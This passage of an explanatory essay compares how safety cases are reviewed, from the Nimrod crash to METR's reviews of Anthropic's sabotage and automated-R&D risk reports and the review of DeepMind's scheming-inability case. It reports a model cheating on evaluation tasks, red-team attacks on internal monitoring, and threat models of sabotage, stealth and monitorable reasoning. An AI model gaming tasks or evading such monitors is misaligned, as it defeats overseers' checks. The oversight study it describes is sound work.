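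QinetiQ was in the process to catch exactly this, but it never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, where its staff asked no intelligent questions, and then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that one QinetiQ manager signed off or approved the reports unread, and that another, whose job was to prevent improper sign-offs, failed to do so.

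QinetiQ was fairly independent by the usual measures, since it was a separate company from the manufacturer and had its own managers and specialists. But Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork about a question they thought they had already answered. A reviewer who assumed the aircraft was unsafe, and who listed its possible hazards before reading the safety case, would have had a fair chance of identifying the danger of fuel near hot pipes.

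Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) reports that the parties signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. It adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in preparing the case, and that very few knew it existed.

### Signs of a hollow review

People with no knowledge of aircraft could have seen most of what went wrong. A board member or an official who cannot judge a fuel system can still look for the same signs elsewhere.

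| Sign | In the Nimrod case | What to ask about another review |
|---|---|---|
| Vague role | QinetiQ never clarified what it had to do | Which documents did the reviewer agree to read, and which questions to answer? |
| No trace of reading | QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read | Do the comments point to particular passages, and did the authors answer them? |
| Unfinished work | 40% of hazards open, 30% unclassified | How many hazards were open on the day of sign-off, and who accepted each one? |
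| Slides in place of the document | Sign-off at a PowerPoint session | How long did the reviewer have the final version? |
| No operators | Kinloss staff took no part | Has anyone who runs or repairs the system read the case? |
| Answer known in advance | The aircraft was "safe anyway" | What did the owner change because of the review? |

A tidy file can pass most of these checks even if the review had little substance. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to chase paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Grading and recording comments can also become a paperwork exercise if reviewers fill the record with small points. The last question in the table is probably the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, although an excellent case might need few changes.

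Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, observed that challenging a case takes different skills from writing one, and that people too often lack the skills to challenge. Haddon-Cave, who cites Kelly, emphasises character as well, distrusting comfortable consensus and wanting a "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". The Ministry of Defence had instead rewarded people for conforming.

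He wanted the armed services to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for operators, because consultants with little practical knowledge had been producing long documents that nobody used. But he wanted regulation and auditing to be thoroughly independent, since reviewers need to be free to make criticisms that authors dislike.

According to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. It rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", which was meant to stop authors from assuming safety. GovConWire (2010) reported that QinetiQ commissioned Sir Robert Nelson to review the criticisms and in April 2010 confirmed the new post of group safety director.

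### In-house review at AI companies

Frontier AI companies also separate the people who assess a model from the people who decide about it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision after other staff and outside experts had commented.

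Anthropic has published the fullest example of an in-house review. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that its models might take on their own initiative, and focused on Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside non-profit, reviewed the report, as did Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for holes in the company's own safety work. The team saw evidence that the report left out, stated its confidence in the conclusions, and agreed with the overall risk assessment, though it doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

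Judged by the Nimrod questions, this was a real review, because the reviewers plainly read the document, disagreed in writing and prompted changes. Anthropic says the exercise led it to revise its threat models substantially and to adjust training so that a model's written reasoning would be easier to monitor and more faithful to how the model reaches its answers. The company called the document a "risk report" because it described a level of risk rather than arguing that a set standard had been met. Haddon-Cave had wanted a similar name, but the British government rejected it.

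It falls short of the nuclear procedure in other ways. Anthropic revised the report over several rounds with the reviewers, and reviewers who have helped with several drafts may find it harder to condemn the final one. The ISA guidance separates the assessment of drafts from the assessment of the final version for much the same reason. Anthropic also published before the two sides had settled all their disagreements, some of which it thought more time might have resolved, so in nuclear terms some comments were still open. Anthropic disclosed this, whereas BAE Systems had concealed its open hazards, so readers of Anthropic's report can give its conclusion less weight accordingly.

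The more important limit is that the report covered models Anthropic had already deployed, so a damning review could not have prevented their release and would have had to force a withdrawal instead. The exercise was a valuable rehearsal, but it gives little evidence of what happens when an internal team opposes a launch a week beforehand.

An in-house team can find errors that outsiders would never see, because it has access to logs, unreleased models and colleagues. It can persuade executives but normally cannot stop a launch they want. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring during testing found that a schedule could outweigh their warnings. An in-house team also usually cannot tell the public what it finds. Its influence depends partly on its members, who may leave. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left by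 early October 2026, and that the company had dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information.

### Insiders who leave and speak

When internal argument fails, or looks pointless, an employee can resign and say why. Jacob Coxon did so on 8 September 2026, after three years of work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his post, which accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said that neither was acting responsibly. He wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but keeps racing because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. He called for co-ordination, possibly including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

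A reviewer of a safety case who is weighing Coxon's warning can consider that he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that pressure would eventually make companies cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

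His warning works better as a defeater for any safety case that relies on the company following its own procedures, since he was not reporting a flaw in a particular case. Such a case needs evidence that the company will still follow those procedures in a race, and the owner's good record under less pressure is not that evidence. He also said that a private company should not be taking this gamble at all, but that is a question of who has the right to decide, which no test result can answer.

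Evan Hubinger, whose LinkedIn page lists him as leader of Anthropic's stress-testing team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Hubinger could consistently sign a safety case for the current model while fearing the system the company plans to build later, which is a reason to check the scope of a safety case before taking comfort from it.

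*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised Hubinger's reply as saying that Anthropic "has no plan yet", which loses the distinction by omitting the words about superintelligence. Hubinger was speaking for himself. Anthropic had recently said that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to Mint, which cited the Associated Press.

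David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was more directly related to safety cases. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he had led the work on its launch reports and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic, which The News International dates to 3 October, he said that OpenAI's problem was its culture and that another rule would not fix it. He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. This approach means accepting that failures will happen, and he expected their consequences to grow as the models did.

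As a safety argument, iterative deployment assumes that every failure will be small enough to recover from, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of that. Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to show, before much more capable models arrive, that those models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, Mint reports. The pauses are a fair reply to the charge that the company never slows down. The rest of the answer lists processes, while Robinson's complaint was about the habits of the people who run them. Neither side offered the public much evidence that people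 could check.

Departing employees have access that outsiders lack and, once they leave, more freedom than in-house reviewers. But they must still protect confidential material, so the public tends to hear their verdict without their evidence, and a general warning is hard to grade, record and resolve. Some AI laws now protect employees who report specific dangers to the authorities. An organiser can act earlier and more simply by asking everyone who leaves a safety team to list their doubts about the current safety cases, claim by claim, while they still have access to the files, and to send the list to both the independent reviewer and management.

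## Review by outside technical experts

A developer can invite outside experts to review its safety case and show them private material, as with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or experts can work from a published case, as in the review of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Invited reviewers see more, but the developer sets the terms. Reviewers of a published case don't need permission, but they have to guess at whatever the developer left out.

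### October 2025: METR's first review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, which covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public, and a draft of its internal team's review. It also shared samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy.

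METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, Anthropic had to state whether it had held back any information that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked the company to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare their accounts. Other reviewers could copy this method with little effort, and it forces a company to state things that a reviewer would otherwise assume.

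The checklist exposed at least one mistake. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic partly relies on reading that reasoning to monitor the model, and such pressure can make the reasoning a less faithful record. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

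Other checks were more limited. METR managed to interview only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown, so it had to trust them.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and with its conclusions on each of the nine routes to catastrophe in the report, but objected to some of the arguments. Anthropic had cited trials in which auditors found a bad trait that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that the planted traits were so broad and easy to trigger that the auditors' success was unsurprising, and that the trials gave little evidence about rare or subtle faults. Anthropic had also judged some kinds of sabotage too complex for the model without explaining how it measured complexity. METR thought that whether they were too complex probably depended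 on the company's precautions, which the report did not describe in enough detail.

### March 2026: a faster review

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR its draft report on 11 February, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. This time METR saw five passages that the public version omits and another draft review by the internal team, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions.

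METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it disagreed with the reasoning on two main points. It thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests of the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, against five for the previous model, although METR warned that it had not run the two comparisons in the same way. If the company's assessment had missed minor misbehaviour, it might have missed something worse. METR also doubted that artificial test scenarios revealed much about behaviour in real use.

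The other disagreement was about how much the model could do alone. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally called this likely or already possible. They changed their answers, possibly under some pressure, after Anthropic followed up with them.

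Private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at the task than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability at that task, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR's familiarity with the earlier report also helped it notice a condition missing from the 2026 report. Anthropic's 2025 conclusion had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The 2026 report omitted it, although it still listed sabotage at other developers as a route to catastrophe. A reviewer new to the subject would have had to think of the condition on their own.

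### May 2026: a conclusion METR believed and a case it did not

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the narrower question of whether Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from the same survey of 16 employees.

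After seeing the questions, METR found that the survey was weaker than it had appeared in March. The answer implying the least risk was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 49% would both have chosen this answer, so even 16 such answers could not establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule the danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". It had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR's earlier experiments with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

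Anthropic had also wrongly counted one of the five employees it followed up with as a no, though that person had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. METR had itself written in March that all five had changed their answers, so a competent outside team had repeated Anthropic's mistake. METR learned of the error only when Anthropic provided more detail for the second review.

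Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even with a perfect survey. The company claimed that the model could not fully automate research and treated that as enough to show low risk. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation. If AI ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the overall direction, research might still accelerate enough to cause the harms that worried Anthropic.

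METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

In safety-case terms, METR's review is a rejection, because Anthropic had not shown that the system was safe enough, even though METR believed for its own reasons that it was. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would hide this. Anyone commissioning a review should therefore ask two separate questions: whether the reviewer thinks the system is safe enough, and whether the case demonstrates it. A reviewer advising before a launch also cannot count months of uneventful public use as evidence.

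| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| Start to publication | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions and replies | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | Removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues | Expected to remove 1 significant and 1 minor issue |
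| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Checked for confidential material; made no changes | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor issue | Could veto publication; made no redactions |

METR called an issue "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably overturn the conclusion. None of the three final reviews contains a critical issue. METR wrote in May that it would probably have used that grade if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough additional evidence.

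In both March and May, METR published two reviews, one of the report as first submitted and one that took account of Anthropic's changes, to avoid judging only a draft it had helped to improve. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. Comparing the two also shows what the review achieved. For instance, Anthropic's March revisions dealt with METR's objection that the company had looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning and had neglected other stages of training.

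### Working from a published case

Google DeepMind's six outside reviewers had much less help. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers credited the company for publishing the case at all, setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests.

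The reviewers had some interest in finding problems. One aim of the project was to investigate whether outside review is valuable, and one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Both the case and the review are public, so readers can allow for this by checking the objections themselves.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, to avoid groupthink. The team could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise. The top claim was about severe harm, which the company had not defined, but the argument seemed to cover only harm from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This case and the company's separate work on misuse could both miss someone deliberately misusing such a model.

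The reviewers then tried to establish which system the case covered. The company had not specified whether it meant the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and safety filters. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The case did not include a simplified description of the system's parts and surroundings, so the reviewers made their own. An insulin pump's safety case would have the same fault if it did not specify whether a phone app could change the dose.

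The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would stay valid. It depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but the developer will be working to improve some of the skills behind those abilities because they make an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted the company to state which observations would invalidate the case.

The team then brainstormed risk pathways, the routes by which the system could cause severe harm, and developed four in detail. They made the list partly to test the company's theory, since a route that needs neither stealth nor awareness would be a counter-example to it. Some pathways led directly to harm, including through ordinary human error. Others began with a gradual weakening of the company's safeguards, for example because staff relied too heavily on AI, and ended in harm only when a later model arrived. The team concluded that unreliability could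 cause severe harm even without hidden goals.

The reviewers decided how strict to be by assessing criticality, the seriousness of what might go wrong, on a scale from the car industry. The scale combines the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it, and how easily someone could control the situation. Google DeepMind said it was concerned with severe harm. Exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and nobody could be sure of controlling it. The reviewers therefore treated the case as highly critical and expected correspondingly strong evidence. Google DeepMind had published no criticality assessment of its own.

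### Testing the logic

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, searched every step for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. Since the company had argued that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, it only had to show that the model lacked one of them. The conclusion therefore seems to have a backup, because if the stealth tests turned out to be wrong, the awareness tests could still support it.

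The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents weaken that fallback because they suggest that severe harm does not require stealth. If so, showing that the model lacks stealth does not show that it is safe, and the whole case depends on its lack of awareness. The reviewers found the awareness premise weak too, because the sources Google DeepMind cited supported the idea that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but did not establish basic awareness as the minimum needed for severe harm.

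Google DeepMind had described its support for the stealth premise as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They called this argument an analogy. The company had also listed several defeaters and expected the case to hold in the near future despite them. But it neither estimated the risk they posed nor explained why that risk was acceptable, so a decision-maker could not knowingly accept these defeaters as residual doubts.

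### Moderate support and weak support

The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported the company's claims. They compared how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. A test provides strong evidence when those two likelihoods are far apart.

In a hypothetical example, the insulin pump's alarm sounds in all 200 laboratory trials with a blocked tube. The narrow claim is that the alarm reliably sounds when the tube blocks, and the broad claim is that it will wake a sleeping patient. A reviewer starts out 50% confident in each claim.

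| | Narrow claim: it sounds | Broad claim: it wakes the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing every trial if the claim is true | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of passing every trial if the claim is false | 5% | 80% |
| Reviewer's confidence after the trials | 95% | 55% |

An unreliable alarm would probably fail at least one trial, so passing them all is good evidence that the alarm sounds reliably. But the trials provide very little evidence about whether it wakes sleeping patients, because an alarm too quiet to wake anyone would usually pass too.

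The Gemini results were similar but less extreme. They gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The reviewers judged the evidence on awareness the same way. A safety case needs the broader claims about deployment, because the company was proposing to rely on the model outside the test.

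The reviewers gave verdicts in words because numbers would have been too subjective. The tests also overlapped, so counting each as separate evidence would have exaggerated their combined weight. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline but did not find the outputs directly useful, and they recommend it only if time permits.

### Three counter-cases

The team also built three counter-cases against parts of the argument that carried much of its weight.

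One outside expert argued that the tests could not justify the company's claim that the model lacked certain abilities altogether, because they showed only how it behaved on particular tasks. The company had also not made clear how the tested system compared with the one staff would use, which might have more tools and more accumulated information.

Another review criticized the comparison between an AI and a human employee. AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, can produce more output than people can realistically check, and can make the same mistake across many copies at once. The people checking may also be tired, rushed or too trusting of automation.

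The last paper argued that product testing alone is never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, organisations must also provide evidence of how they develop and manage the product. This objection would apply even if Google DeepMind improved every test, so it is useful to a board deciding what to ask for next.

The verdict may be harsh on Google DeepMind, because the reviewers held its safety case to the standard for supporting a deployment decision without knowing whether the company had used it that way. If the case was only research, the missing hazard analysis matters less, but the objection to the stealth premise still matters. The reviewers thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

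Working at a distance also wasted effort, because the team spent some of its three months reconstructing things the company may already have had. With closer contact, it could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and waited. But having to build its own system model and risk pathways also led the team to question the framework of the case, whereas METR mostly worked through Anthropic's case claim by claim. This is another reason to pair an invited review with one that works from published material.

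### Reviews since May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies took part, but METR wrote the assessment itself, so they did not choose its structure. Reviewers can also test a company's evidence directly. METR lists two exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring systems, at Anthropic in March and, with someone from Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

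Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. The 186-page report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed one section of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

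METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That review drew on a much deeper investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that the work took 11 weeks and included interviews with employees. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI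 itself.

Anthropic had already finished training two newer models by the time METR gave its verdict on the July ones. A separate investigation covered recent progress, but only because the company had agreed to it earlier in the year.

### Access on the developer's terms

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026, but METR published all three. Throughout the March and May reviews, METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had not appeared. This freedom is a useful safeguard and easy to write into a contract. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's power to redacting confidential material. By November, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

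Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

Experts can review a safety case without a contract only if someone publishes it. The Gemini reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing again, so they tried to keep theirs constructive. A law or a customer's contract could require publication, which otherwise depends on goodwill that can disappear after one bad review.

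In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

### Reviewers and developers who know each other

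Part of Gyges's evidence comes from METR, which discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Money is less of a problem. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A company could therefore put more pressure on METR by withdrawing access than by withholding a fee.

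In every review of Anthropic's reports, METR has agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers may be too friendly, or the risk may have been low, but their other findings make simple loyalty an unlikely explanation. In May they called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November they reported that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

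Shared blind spots are harder to rule out than favouritism, and moving METR to another building would not remove them. Adding a reviewer from aviation or nuclear power might help, because the Gemini team found its strongest counter-examples outside AI.

### No duty to act

None of these reviewers could stop a launch or compel a change. In March, for instance, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it, but Anthropic was free to decline. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and it updated the one for automated AI research in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in November. An owner who wants to show that outside review matters could agree in advance to follow the nuclear industry's procedure for closing comments.

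Anthropic also has no firm duty to seek reviews. In its current safety policy, the company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report.

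The August report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and not an outside reviewer. METR later reviewed two of the report's sections, using material that Anthropic supplied. If the trust had requested a review, people who do not run the company would have made the decision to commission it, and thezvi thought the trust should make such a request next time at the very least.

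## How to expose value judgements to challenge

METR and Anthropic could agree that a risk was "very low" without settling whether that was acceptable. The owner of a safety case has to decide how much risk is tolerable and make several other value judgements. The owner can easily leave these judgements in definitions and scope notes, where critics will struggle to find them.

### Where values enter

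| Judgement | In the insulin pump's case | In a frontier AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms are in scope | Injuries count; anxiety about relying on a machine does not | Sabotage counts; lost jobs do not |
| What counts as severe | A coma, or any night in hospital | 50 deaths, 1,000 deaths or $1 billion |
| How much risk is tolerable | One death a year among 100,000 users | A stated chance of catastrophe each year, or an unstated one |
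| Who bears the risk | Mainly patients who live alone | Often people who never use the model |
| Who must prove what | The owner must show that the alarm works, or a critic must show that it fails | The developer must show that the model cannot do great harm, or a critic must show that it can |

A single total for risk does not show who bears it. If a chemical works stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of one large tank, its neighbours are safer, but its workers face more risk because they have to change the drums over. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses this example in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* and tells owners to weigh the workers' added risk against the benefits. A safety case that gave only the expected number of deaths could report an improvement without mentioning that the workers' risk had risen.

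The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side that bears it will usually lose. British regulators put most of it on the owner. Uncertainty does not excuse an owner from taking precautions, and an owner who wants to omit one must argue that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, rather than only slightly greater than the benefit.

### The dispute over "severe harm"

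Google DeepMind's safety case never defined the "severe harm" it ruled out, but the company had described both extremes in other work. It considered the permanent destruction of humanity clearly severe. It excluded harms that happen regularly, such as fatal crashes caused by human drivers, so a self-driving car crash doesn't count. It left society to decide which harms in between are severe.

The company had a respectable reason, since nobody has authorised an AI company to decide how many deaths make a disaster. But its staff still had to choose which dangers to test for and which results to worry about, so they used some threshold in practice, and outsiders could not see it. Even the car example contains a value judgement, because it treats a death as equally bad whoever is driving. Bloomfield and Rushby report a different judgement, that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times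 less tolerable than those caused by human drivers.

The outside reviewers could not proceed without defining catastrophic harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two existing definitions of large-scale harm. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, defines catastrophic harm as death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Britain's National Protective Security Authority calls a harm severe if it kills 101 to 1,000 people, injures thousands or costs billions of pounds. The reviewers based their own threshold on the British figures for deaths and injuries. An accident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic in New York but would not meet the reviewers' threshold for deaths.

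The reviewers' choice is open to argument, but they published the figures and their source. A critic can ask why a scale from protective security should be used for AI, or propose a figure of 50 deaths and work out what would change. Nobody could challenge Google DeepMind's term in this way, because it is undefined.

Developers often avoid stating a limit on risk by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't express how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its framework promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining it. The developer pointed out that the science of AI risk assessment is still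 immature. The evaluators replied that it should state its present tolerance anyway, because it will operate with one whether or not it states it.

Many organisations also assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Developers use different baselines, and the choice can decide the result. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest release, every increase may look small while the total risk keeps rising without anyone having approved that total.

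### Tolerability of risk

Britain has had public numbers for tolerable risk since the 1980s. They began with the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines, because he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Its parent commission invited comments, published all of them and issued a revised version in 1992.

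HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it pretty much as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect that person to keep reducing it where possible.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other work hazards and divided risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out an activity in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits. In the tolerable region, the owner must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable region, HSE does not usually ask for further precautions, but the owner must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

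| Risk | Boundary |
|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable above about 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below about 1 in 1 million a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | Intolerable if more frequent than once in 5,000 years |

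HSE based these numbers largely on risks that people already ran. A risk of around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers, such as coalface miners or roofers, ordinarily accepted. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave. This is a reasonable way to start, but moving from what people put up with to what they should have to put up with involves a value judgement. A miner may have run a risk of 1 in 1,000 because the pit was the only employer in town.

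The limit for accidents that kill 50 people has an openly political origin. HSE derived it from studies of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those plants to be only just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

Extending that limit to larger accidents requires another judgement. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people, 20 times as many, is intolerable when it happens more than once in 100,000 years. If people's dread of large accidents means the frequency should fall with the square of the deaths, the limit becomes once in 2 million years. Buhl and colleagues' sketch for frontier AI, which used one in ten million a year for 1,000 deaths, is stricter than both. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, so AI developers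 cannot use it to decide which figure is right. But choosing between the two rules means deciding how much worse one large disaster is than many small accidents, even though the choice looks technical.

### The argument about fixed limits

The main criticism of a fixed limit is that it can make people plan for unrealistic disasters. To guarantee that nobody exceeds the limit, assessors tend to assume the worst at every step, so they overestimate the risk, alarm the public and impose precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

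HSE replies that a limit is only one of three tests, and that each of the others also fails if used alone. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so it could justify exposing a few people to a terrible risk if enough others gained. Requiring the best available technology would mean that a furniture factory had to be as clean as one that makes medicines. HSE therefore uses the limit to rule out the worst risks, compares costs and benefits below it, and expects good practice everywhere. It also treats its numbers as guidelines that officials should interpret with common sense.

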